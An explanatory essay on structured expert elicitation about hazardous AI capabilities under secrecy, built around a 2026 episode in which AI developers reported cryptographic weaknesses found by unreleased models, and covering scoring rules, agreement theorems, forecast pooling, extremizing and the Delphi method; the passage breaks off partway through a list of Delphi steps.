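# Structured expert elicitation on hazardous AI capabilities when the evidence is secret

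## What is structured expert elicitation, and why is the evidence on AI hazards secret?

Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for questioning experts, recording their judgements as numbers and combining those numbers into one answer. Scientists and regulators use it when they must make a decision before the data are available. They have used it to assess reactor accidents, volcanic eruptions and the future of the ice sheets. AI companies and governments now face such decisions about hazardous capabilities, meaning things an AI system can do that would materially help cause large-scale harm, such as aiding a cyberattack or weapons work. But much of the evidence on those capabilities is secret, sometimes even from the experts whose judgement is needed.

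The difficulty became public in the first week of December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on the same day the NSA had told the people who run and supply the most sensitive US military and classified systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption methods that should withstand attacks by a future quantum computer.

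A day later, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, supported the Americans' account, telling journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether quantum computers were involved, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

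On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any algorithm and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

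### What an outsider could infer

It is hard to doubt that there is a real discovery behind these statements. Two rival companies, three American agencies and a British one have endorsed them, and both companies are spending money to switch to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, a step that had been several years away. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the mathematical cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA quite rare. But these endorsements are not all independent checks. The British agency heard from the NSA, which heard from the companies, and nobody has told the public who worked through the mathematics at each step. The companies say they made their discoveries "separately", but their statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weakness, which would mean each confirmed the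 other's result, or different ones that only one company found.

Outsiders got further on the question of which algorithms, mostly by reading one document closely. In an advisory, the NSA told operators to record the methods their systems use and to look in particular for several it does not approve, among them every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. (Elliptic curves are mathematical objects on which much of the web relies to agree keys and sign messages; the number gives the size in bits.) Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, reasoned from the gaps:

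- The NSA had in effect singled out the 256-bit curves, including the very common P-256.
- It had left RSA, the older method that rests on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, off the list.
- It had gone against its own earlier advice and allowed a hybrid of old and new methods, which Valsorda took as a sign of haste, since the hybrid is the most widely available option.
- It had mentioned no breakthrough in quantum hardware, without which a new quantum attack would threaten nobody yet.

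Valsorda concluded that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers and that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

Garrett (2026), a security developer who disclaims any expertise in cryptography, pointed out a weakness in this kind of reading in *What do we do with keys?* The NSA typically recommends one algorithm in each family, so its silence about another does not mean that the other is insecure, although Garrett too found the list slightly odd. Matishak and Martin noted that the NSA does not call the listed methods broken or weakened, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. The objection has force, because an NSA with no secret, merely in a hurry about quantum computers, might have published much the same list. The agency's change of mind about hybrids is arguably better evidence, because it had less reason to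 make that change in ordinary times, but it is mainly evidence of urgency, and we can learn little from it about which algorithm is in trouble.

Experts differ on whether to treat RSA as at risk. Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring, though he allowed that they might instead have proved factoring inherently hard. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Prince had received a briefing, so his wider warning may reflect something that Bellovin, who had no inside knowledge, did not know. Prince may also just prefer advice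 that is easy to follow.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects more scraps of information like this. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considers reliable that somebody had broken P-256, with the warning that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They may apply it to any attack that takes less computation than promised, even if nobody has enough computing power to carry it out. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

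Bellovin calls Valsorda's analysis the best he has seen and builds on it, so both rely on the same list in one advisory. Treating them as separate sources would count the same evidence twice. The extent to which several experts' judgements rest on the same evidence is called evidence overlap. Readers can spot it here only because both experts wrote in public and linked to what they had read.

Outsiders could not infer the facts most needed for a decision, such as the resources the attack requires or how soon another laboratory might find it. By contrast, Anthropic had published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics beneath the new post-quantum standards, on November 30, after showing the results to outside cryptographers and the US government. By December 3, Bellovin could write that the lattice attack mattered little in practice without a quantum computer "noticeably larger than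 the size of the universe". In the same post, he had only indirect clues about the secret discovery, which he called tea leaves.

### From statements to numbers

An elicitation would begin with the wording of the question. "No immediate and widespread threat" is hard to score because, as Valsorda observed, it allows for a threat that is immediate but not widespread because the attack takes so many resources. "Broken" is no better. The facilitator is the person or team that runs the panel, collects the answers and decides what to pass on. They would write a target question, meaning one whose true answer is not yet known but which events could settle. A made-up example is "Before the end of 2027, will anyone outside the US government and the two companies recover a private key from the P-256 curve, for less than ten million dollars of computing?"

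The facilitator then chooses the experts, gives them whatever evidence the rules allow, and asks each for a probability, usually in private and often with a rationale (written reasons for the estimate). Procedures differ after that. In the Delphi method, developed through military research at the RAND Corporation early in the Cold War, experts see feedback from the group and answer again. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who score better on test questions. Some panels estimate a quantity instead of the probability of a yes-or-no event. For AI hazards, that quantity is often uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.

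"Elicitation" has a second meaning in AI testing, and both meanings can appear in the same document. Testers elicit a model by trying to draw out its full ability with better prompts, extra tools, further training or more attempts. A tester who stops early will report less ability than an attacker may later draw out. The experts on a panel depend on this kind of elicitation, so when a company reports that its model failed at a dangerous task, they should want to know how hard the testers tried, which the company may not disclose.

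A probability estimate is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) for how likely the expert thinks an event is. If an expert gives 30% and the event happens, that is little evidence that the estimate was wrong. Over many questions, we can measure the expert's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated expert gives 20%, about one in five happen. A well-calibrated expert can still be unhelpful. Someone who knows that a tenth of all alarms turn out to be serious, and who answers 10% every time, has excellent calibration but cannot tell anybody which alarms to worry about.

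The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. For each question, take the gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average over all $N$ questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Suppose an expert gave three events 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happened. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.047. Answering 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, so some authors report figures twice as large.)

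The score also gives experts a reason to be honest. An expert who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ should expect a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The report affects only the first term, which vanishes when $p = q$, so the expert does best by reporting $q$. But computing the score requires the outcome, 1 or 0, so no one can score the answers if the people who know whether P-256 was broken keep quiet.

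The last step is to combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts answer a target question with 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The mean (the sum divided by five) is 16.4%, and the median (the middle answer in ranked order) is 5%. Both are forms of equal weighting, since every expert has the same influence, but a company that had promised to act at 10% would act if it used the mean but not if it used the median.

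Facilitators often prefer the median because one extreme answer has little effect on it, but this can be a problem when the evidence is secret. Suppose the fifth expert is the only one who has had a government briefing. The median would be 5% whether she answered 6% or 99%, so nearly all the information in her answer would be lost. The mean would reflect her answer more, but would still be far below it. If she has no special knowledge and is easily alarmed, the median is the better choice. The facilitator cannot tell from the five numbers which is the case.

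### Why the evidence stays secret

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, because some details would help an attacker. In mathematics even a hint helps, since someone who knows that a weakness exists, and in which algorithm, can stop searching elsewhere. If Valsorda read the NSA's advisory correctly, it already contained such a hint. The companies more or less conceded that secrecy offers limited protection. They wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If that is right, secrecy gives defenders more time but does little else.

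How much time they need depends on the flaw. When security researchers find a bug in a program, they commonly tell its maintainers and keep quiet until a fix is out, often with a deadline of about 90 days. Once the bug is fixed, the reason for secrecy is gone. A weakness in the mathematics can't be patched this way, because everyone has to replace the method itself. Whitehouse held to a British timetable under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030, and Matishak and Martin give American deadlines that run from 2030 to 2035. In a case like this one, the usual argument for a few months of silence could extend to years.

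When a state classifies evidence, the people who hold it can no longer choose whether to disclose it. Governments classify what they learn from each other, as the British case illustrates, and they also test some unreleased models without disclosing the results. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who described sweeping restrictions that the NSA is considering on AI companies' cryptography research. Soghoian, citing Reuters, writes that the NSA has already shut that research down and has proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, a company might no longer be free to take a result to outside cryptographers, as Anthropic did with its lattice papers. Soghoian also says he understands that the people who know the details have sworn secrecy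 and risk losing access if they talk. He cites no document for this, but that risk would be a strong incentive to stay silent for anyone whose life's work is cryptography.

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Rivals would value knowing how a company trained a model, what tools its testers used, how much computing a result took and how good the next product is. Companies treat such information as trade secrets and bind outside testers and advisers with non-disclosure agreements. Outsiders find it hard to tell this commercial motive from the protective one. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the discovery dates of the weaknesses they reported. A date would seem to help an attacker very little, though it might hint at which model did the work. It would also help a competitor and let critics test the companies' assurance that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". Prince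 said he could not give all the details yet, but in the post that Ma quotes he did not explain whether a contract, a law or his own discretion stopped him.

The difference matters in practice to anyone setting up a panel, because different people can lift each restriction. A company can waive its own agreement immediately, but it cannot declassify information. Once a flaw is patched, the argument for keeping it secret no longer applies, whether or not anyone formally lifts the restriction.

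### Who does not see the evidence

Estimates suffer when some experts on a panel have evidence they cannot share with the others. If Prince and Valsorda sat on the same panel, Prince would have had a briefing that he could not repeat, while Valsorda would have the public advisory. Experts on a panel normally help each other by correcting facts and pointing out what someone has missed, but a briefed expert who may not speak looks to the others like a person with a strong hunch. The facilitator may also lose track of how much the experts' evidence overlaps, since three experts with alarming numbers could all have sat through the same briefing. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may lack some of each other's evidence, since they made their discoveries separately and have not disclosed how much they have since shown each other.

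When the experts see all the evidence but the decision-maker sees only their number, the estimate may be as good as it would have been in the open, but it is harder to use. A head of security at a hospital who receives a bare "15%" cannot tell whether the experts agreed on 15% or split between almost nothing and near certainty. When a new fact appears in the news, she does not know whether they had already considered it. She also cannot adapt the judgement to her own circumstances. SMBlog points out that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, and worries about adversaries who record traffic now to decrypt it decades later; most organisations have few such secrets. How quickly the hospital should act depends on what the attack costs and how fast it is likely to improve. Soghoian fears that people who lack this information will rush, and that a rushed migration will cost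 more than a planned one and take down important systems.

Sometimes the experts and the decision-maker can see the evidence and only the public cannot. The estimate and the decision can then both be sound, but outsiders cannot correct them if they are wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves wrote that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them, and a claim about how dangerous an attack is could earn trust in the same way if critics could examine it. Outsiders also cannot score the panel afterwards, so a group that has been wrong for years may look as reliable as one that has been right. They have to rely on reputation instead, and the NSA's is poor among the people best placed to judge. Soghoian describes it as an agency that much of the cryptographic community regards as a malicious actor, even though it has been the most useful source of technical information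 in this affair.

A cleared reviewer, an outsider allowed to see secret evidence on condition of not disclosing it, can correct some of the errors that secrecy would otherwise leave in place. Whitehouse, as an official of an allied government, was in a similar position. He could tell the public that the discovery was valid, but not which algorithms it affects.

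## What can experts learn from each other if they share only probabilities?

An expert who has had a secret briefing usually cannot repeat it, but she may be free to state a probability. Colleagues who trust her can then infer what kind of evidence she might have seen. If everyone thought an attack had a 10% chance of working and she now says 40%, she has probably seen something alarming, and they should raise their own estimates too. Research in economics and statistics suggests that ideal reasoners could, in theory, learn a lot this way, though some of the theory's assumptions fit a panel on hazardous AI badly.

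### The agreement theorems

The basic result comes from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person gives before seeing any private evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Common knowledge means that both people know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

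To prove this, suppose Alice's and Bob's probabilities are common knowledge and Alice's is 40%. She would then say 40% in every situation that the two of them cannot publicly rule out, whatever she has seen in private. The average over all those situations is therefore also 40%, and it depends only on the shared prior and on what is public. By the same argument, Bob's probability must equal that average, so he also says 40%.

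Two experts can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In Aumann's example, there are four equally likely states of the world, and the event happens in states 1 and 4. Alice can tell only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob can tell only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, but they still disagree because Bob cannot be sure that Alice knows his.

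They can fix this by exchanging probabilities. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that if two people with a common prior take turns stating their probabilities, and revise them after each statement, they will agree after a finite number of steps, provided each could have received only finitely many different pieces of evidence. In the example, Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4, because he would have been certain in that state. Alice still says 1/2. She would now have said 0 in state 3, so Bob rules that out too and moves to 1/2. They would also have reached 1/2 if they had told each other all their evidence.

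For any number of rounds, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. In theory, then, a facilitator who stops because nobody is changing their estimate may stop too early. Auditing a panel is also difficult, because an outsider who sees only the probabilities can't tell whether the experts reasoned well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later showed, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a perfectly rational conversation. The only exception is when one person claims certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In their example, two people agree on 1/4 four times in a row and then both jump to 3/4.

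The theorems assume people who reason perfectly, are honest, trust each other, and know what sorts of evidence the others might have. Real experts may not meet these conditions, and secrecy especially undermines the last one. Aumann describes two people who have each watched some tosses of the same coin, whose bias they don't know, without knowing how many tosses the other has watched. One sees three heads in four and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees one head in four and says 1/3. But 2/3 is also the right answer for someone who has seen a single toss come up heads, so the listener can't tell at first how much evidence is behind the number. Ideal reasoners would get around this by continuing to exchange probabilities. A human panellist who hears "40%" from a colleague, and doesn't know whether it rests on a rumour or a month of testing, will probably give more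 weight to her own evidence.

The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful. Aumann mentions Delphi as a practical method for reaching agreement, and remarks that reconciling probabilities makes sense if people are implicitly exchanging information, but not if they simply started from different priors. Two experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is in general may give very different probabilities after reading the same test result. In computer science, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) proves that parties who satisfy certain calibration conditions can reach agreement without a common prior or perfect reasoning, and *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to whether the agreed answer also uses everyone's information. But a panel on a secret hazard may answer five questions and never learn the outcomes, so nobody could check its calibration.

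### How experts can agree and still miss the answer

Suppose Alice and Bob each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and estimate the probability that their bits match. Each says 50%, because the other's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Neither learns anything from the other's answer, because each would have said 50% whichever bit they saw. They would keep saying 50% however many times they exchanged probabilities. But if Alice revealed her bit, Bob would know whether the bits match, and Alice would learn it from his new answer of 0% or 100%.

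Experts on AI hazards can agree on a probability even when their combined evidence would change it. Suppose a model has written an exploit for one of two equally common versions of a program, and the attack works only if the target runs that version. A government expert knows which version the target runs, which is classified. A company's expert knows which version the exploit fits, which is a trade secret. If they share only probabilities, both say 50% and the facilitator reports a reassuring consensus, even though the two facts together would show whether the versions match.

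Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition that excludes such cases. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is less useful to someone who already has the other, as when two teams run similar tests of the same ability, and complements if each is more useful. The bits in the two-bit case are complements, because Bob's bit is useless alone but removes all the remaining error for someone who knows Alice's. Frongillo and colleagues proved that when the evidence consists of substitutes (in a fairly strict sense, which must still hold after any partial exchange), experts who nearly agree are also close to what they would believe with all the evidence pooled. However, somebody has to know enough about the evidence to say whether the condition holds.

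Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted that cases like the two-bit one are rare in their model. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, an online review that shares the 1982 paper's title, shows why with dice. If two people each roll a fair die and estimate the probability that their results match, both say 1/6 whatever they rolled. If the dice are slightly loaded, a person who rolled a six might say 17.0%, whereas a different roll would have led them to say 16.4%. The listener can then infer the roll from the number and work out whether the results match.

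This does little to help a real panel. Experts who round to the nearest five percentage points would say 15% after any of those rolls. And if a panellist gave a probability exact enough for her colleagues to reconstruct what she saw, she would have disclosed the secret the rules were meant to protect.

How agreement is measured also matters when the hazard is unlikely. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in ten billion, their estimates are very close in squared distance, the measure behind the Brier score. Frongillo and colleagues point out that these experts disagree strongly in any ordinary sense, and extend their result to measures that reflect this disagreement.

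### Pooling in odds form

When the experts can't reach agreement by reasoning, the facilitator has to combine their answers, and the right way to do that depends on how much their evidence overlaps. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 10% is odds of 1/9 and 40% is odds of 2/3. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event happens divided by its probability if the event does not happen.

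Take two experts who share a prior of 10% and who each say 40% after seeing their evidence. Each has moved from odds of 1/9 to odds of 2/3, so each one's evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of (2/3) ÷ (1/9) = 6. If their evidence is independent, both ratios count. Writing $O_0$ for the prior odds, $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the two likelihood ratios and $O_1$ and $O_2$ for the experts' odds, the pooled odds are

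$$O = O_0 \times L_1 \times L_2 = \frac{O_1 O_2}{O_0} = \frac{1}{9} \times 6 \times 6 = 4,$$

which is a probability of 80%. If both experts read the same briefing, there is only one likelihood ratio of 6 to apply, and the answer is still 40%. ("Independent" here means independent once we know whether the event is true. Two experts with good evidence will tend to agree simply because they are both tracking the truth.)

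If the experts' evidence partly overlaps, the combined probability falls in between. Suppose they share a briefing with a ratio of 3, and each also has private evidence with a ratio of 2. Each arrives at 3 × 2 = 6 and says 40%, as before. Together they have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives odds of 12/9, or a probability of about 57%. The same pair of answers is therefore consistent with a combined probability of 40%, 57% or 80%. The mean and the median are 40% in every case, which is right only if the second expert adds no evidence.

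*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) makes the same point with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Someone draws a coin and flips it, and it comes up heads. An expert who sees this should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed. Two experts who each report 2/3 can't tell from those numbers alone whether they saw the same flip, in which case the pooled probability is 2/3, or separate flips of the same coin, in which case it is 4/5.

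A facilitator who doesn't know how much the experts' evidence overlaps could average over the possibilities. In another example from the online review, two people each see heads from a coin that is biased nine to one in an unknown direction, and each says 90% that it favours heads. There is an even chance that they saw the same flip. Their best estimate from the numbers alone is about 94%, but with full information it would be 90% if they saw the same flip and 99% if they didn't. For a panel under secrecy, the easiest improvement may be to find out who has read which documents, since this can sometimes be disclosed when the contents cannot.

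### Extremizing

Most panels don't attempt this calculation and take some kind of average instead. Averages of probabilities tend to be too cautious, so forecasters often extremize them, which means moving them closer to 0% or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron et al., 2014) explains why this helps. First, the probability scale has ends. An expert who thinks something has a 2% chance can err upwards by a lot but downwards by only two points, so random error pulls the mean towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem. Second, experts know they have only part of the evidence, so they sensibly give less extreme probabilities. When five experts with different evidence all do this, their average is too cautious, because together they know much more than any one of them does. Using the median does not help with this.

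*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) defines extremizing as a move directly away from the prior. This is more precise than many authors' description of it as a move towards the nearer end of the scale, 0% or 100%, which can be badly wrong for hazards. The two experts who went from 10% to 40% have both seen alarming evidence. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 80%, but pushing their average towards 0% would lower it (squaring the odds gives 31%).

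A version that starts from the prior, for $n$ experts, is

$$\log O = \log O_0 + a\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log O_i - \log O_0\right).$$

The factor $a$ is in effect the number of independent experts on the panel. Setting $a = 1$ assumes they have all read the same thing, and setting $a = n$ assumes their evidence is fully independent. In the example with the half-shared briefing, the correct $a$ is about 1.4.

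Large factors are risky if the prior is uncertain. The five experts from the last section answered 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. Averaging their log odds gives 9%. If we treat their evidence as independent, the formula gives 6% with a prior of 10%, but 98% with a prior of 2%. A facilitator would need to know much more about the base rate before reporting either number, and for a new kind of AI hazard there may be no base rate that the experts accept.

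Satopää and colleagues tried to put the choice of factor on a firmer footing. They model the evidence as a pool of small particles, each counting for or against the event. Each expert sees a fraction $\delta$ of the pool, and any two experts share a fraction $\lambda$ of what they see. In the symmetric case the panel's average should be multiplied by

$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-\delta\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{(N-1)\lambda + 1},$$

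where $N$ is the number of experts, on a scale (the probit scale) that measures distance from 50% in units of a bell curve. Suppose five experts each see a tenth of the evidence, and their average is 60%. With no overlap, $\alpha$ is about 6.7 and the combined answer is 96%. With half of each expert's evidence shared with each colleague, $\alpha$ falls to about 1.7 and the answer to 67%. With complete overlap it stays at 60%. Even moderate overlap removes most of the case for extremizing.

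They tested the method on forecasts by 44 "superforecasters", who had placed in the top 1% in the previous year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions covered 123 world events, of which 23 happened, with about 24 forecasts for each. The simple mean had a Brier score of 0.132, averages on the log-odds and probit scales scored 0.128, and the new method scored 0.123. Someone who knew the overall frequency in advance and gave it as every forecast would have scored 0.152. The new method's gain was small, and they present the test as an illustration, not a thorough evaluation.

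It would be hard to repeat on a secret panel. The model assumes a prior of 50%, which is far too high for most catastrophes. It also estimates the overlap in evidence from the forecasts, partly by assuming that people with similar evidence give similar answers. With five experts there are very few answers to estimate from, and two experts with separate but equally alarming evidence would look the same as two who had attended the same briefing.

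Practical advice from this research is therefore mostly qualitative. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that an average from close collaborators needs little extremizing, and one from widely different sources needs a lot. Satopää and colleagues note that teams of superforecasters, who share what they know, often need almost none. A panel of safety staff from one company probably resembles such a team. A panel with a cryptographer, an intelligence official and a company's tester may need a lot, unless they all rely on the same leaked document. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, warns that the extremizing factor gives whoever combines the forecasts one more free choice. When outsiders cannot see the evidence, a facilitator should fix the factor before seeing the answers, because choosing it afterwards would be an easy way to reach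 a number that somebody wants.

### Guarantees for the worst case

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) looks for a good rule for combining experts' probabilities when the facilitator knows almost nothing about their evidence. It chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is how much the rule's expected squared error exceeds that of someone who has all the evidence and knows how it arose. It also equals the average squared gap between the rule's probability and that person's, so its square root gives a typical gap in probability.

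With no restriction on the evidence, the worst case is the two-bit example, and nothing beats ignoring the experts and saying 50%. With restrictions, the guarantees improve a lot, as the best known figures for two experts show:

| What the facilitator can assume | Smallest worst-case regret | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 50 points |
| One expert knows everything the other knows | 0.0225 | 15 points |
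| Evidence is independent, given the outcome | 0.0225 to 0.0226 | 15 points |
| Evidence is independent, given hidden conditions that leave the outcome uncertain | 0.0234 to 0.0255 | 15 to 16 points |

The figures in the last row come from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026). Earlier models assumed that enough evidence would settle the outcome. Chen and colleagues allow for events that stay uncertain whatever the experts know, which is more realistic for questions such as whether someone will break a cipher by a certain date. They prove that this makes the problem strictly harder, and that a simple weighted sum of the experts' log odds comes close to the best possible rule. The older rules they tried on this problem all had a regret above 0.03.

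Plain averaging does worse than the best rule when one expert knows everything the other knows and more. If one expert has learned the truth and the other knows nothing and says 50%, the average falls 25 points short of the right answer. The briefed expert has this kind of advantage, so the facilitator does better with a rule that gives more weight to the more informative forecast. But Arieli and colleagues show that always following the more extreme forecast can do even worse than averaging.

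If many experts have independent evidence and the facilitator knows the prior, their pooled answer is as good as one based on all the evidence. But Arieli and colleagues proved that if the facilitator doesn't know the prior, the best performance the facilitator can guarantee gets worse as the panel grows, approaching what they could guarantee by always answering 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, also find that knowing the prior helps. They study panels of any size that forecast a quantity from evidence that consists of substitutes, and ask what share of the possible improvement over the prior a rule for combining forecasts can guarantee. For five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20%, and averaging guarantees about 34%. A facilitator who knows the prior can guarantee 41% by pushing the average away from it by the right amount. But no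 fixed amount suits both a panel whose evidence is identical and one whose evidence is independent.

These guarantees hold even for the least favourable evidence the assumptions allow, and ordinary panels should do better. But a typical gap of 15 points is large if a company has promised to act once the probability reaches 10%. The clearest practical lesson is to ask the experts for a base rate, and record it as a prior, before anybody opens the secret file.

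### Asking experts to predict each other's answers

The cognitive scientist Dražen Prelec has proposed getting more information from experts by also asking each of them to predict how the others will answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the standard example, which asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. The people who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who say no expect to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" gets more votes than the group predicted, and Prelec's method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer.

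Prelec and colleagues explain it with two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would vote yes in the real world, and 90% would in a world where Philadelphia was the capital. People know these percentages but not which world they are in, so their predictions of the yes vote fall between 60% and 90%. About 60% actually vote yes, which is below the predictions, so the answer must be no. They also prove that no method using only votes and confidence could always find the right answer. They construct two questions and, in both, two thirds of people vote yes with confidence 2/3 and one third vote no with confidence 5/6, but the right answer is no for one question and yes for the other.

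The surprisingly popular rule did well in tests with state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and prices of artworks. Across 490 items it made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. The art results are the most suggestive for hazards. Each voter takes into account the shared knowledge that most paintings are cheap, so a majority of professionals recognised a $100,000 work as expensive only about 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from a half to about a quarter. A panel whose members all know that disasters are rare could be biased in the same way against predicting one.

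The rule is much less reliable on small panels. In the Philadelphia model, if the two worlds are equally likely at the start, a yes voter should predict 78% yes votes and a no voter 66%. With five voters, the rule gives the wrong answer whenever four or five vote yes, which happens 34% of the time in the model's true world. This is still better than a majority vote, which is wrong 68% of the time. With thirty voters, the rule's error rate is about 4%. But these calculations assume that each vote rests on separate evidence. If all thirty voters have read the same report, the panel is effectively much smaller.

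It also doesn't distinguish a lone expert who has secret evidence from one who is just easily alarmed. Suppose that four of five experts say an attack is unlikely and predict that 5% of the panel will disagree. The fifth has had a briefing, says an attack is likely, and predicts that 20% will agree with her. On average the panel predicted that 8% would say "likely", and 20% did, so her answer is surprisingly popular and wins. It would also have won if she had had no briefing and was just easily alarmed, unless she had predicted that at least 80% of the panel would agree. With five people, one unexpected vote is enough. Secrecy also makes the predictions worse, because experts who don't know who has been briefed have little basis for guessing how the others will vote.

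Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum of 2004, uses the same two questions to reward honesty. It scores an expert's prediction for accuracy, and scores her own answer by taking the ratio of its actual share of votes to its predicted share, then the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that 30% of people give when the group predicted 20% earns log(1.5), and an answer less common than predicted earns a negative score. If the others answer honestly, and everyone shares a prior and reasons well, each expert expects to score best by being honest. Unlike the Brier score, this method doesn't require knowing the outcome, so in principle a facilitator could use it for a question whose answer will stay classified for decades.

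The original result relies on a large group. In a panel of five, each vote moves the actual share by 20 percentage points, so luck strongly affects the scores. Chen and colleagues cite more recent methods of this kind for small groups and for experts of different types. But a method that doesn't check answers against the outcome can reward only honesty, not accuracy. Experts who had all read the same misleading briefing could all be wrong even if they answered truthfully and predicted each other's answers perfectly.

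## How does the Delphi method work, and what remains when reasons are withheld?

The first Delphi study dealt with a secret question. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation asked seven experts to think like a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel had four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After several rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, and the highest answer fell from a hundred times the lowest to about twice it. The report stayed secret for about ten years. Because the war never happened, nobody found out whether the later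 answers were more accurate.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963) eventually described their experiment publicly in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. They sent out five questionnaires, about a week apart, and interviewed the experts after the first and third. They asked each expert for a number, the reasoning behind it, and what data would help. Between rounds they passed on data that experts had requested, such as output figures for steel mills, and considerations that experts had raised, such as how far the grid could reroute electric power. They tried to hide the experts' conclusions from one another to avoid biasing them. Members of a panel on a secret AI hazard, by contrast, may usually share their conclusions but not the facts behind them.

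### The steps of a Delphi panel

Later panels relied more on the group's numbers. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, described a version with four questionnaires, which goes roughly like this:

1. The experts answer the target question privately.
2. The facilitator reports the group's median and quartiles (the quartiles mark off the middle half of the answers). The experts answer again, and anyone still outside the middle half writes a rationale.
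3. The facilitator edits the rationales and sends them round with the new statistics. The experts answer a third time, and some write counterarguments.
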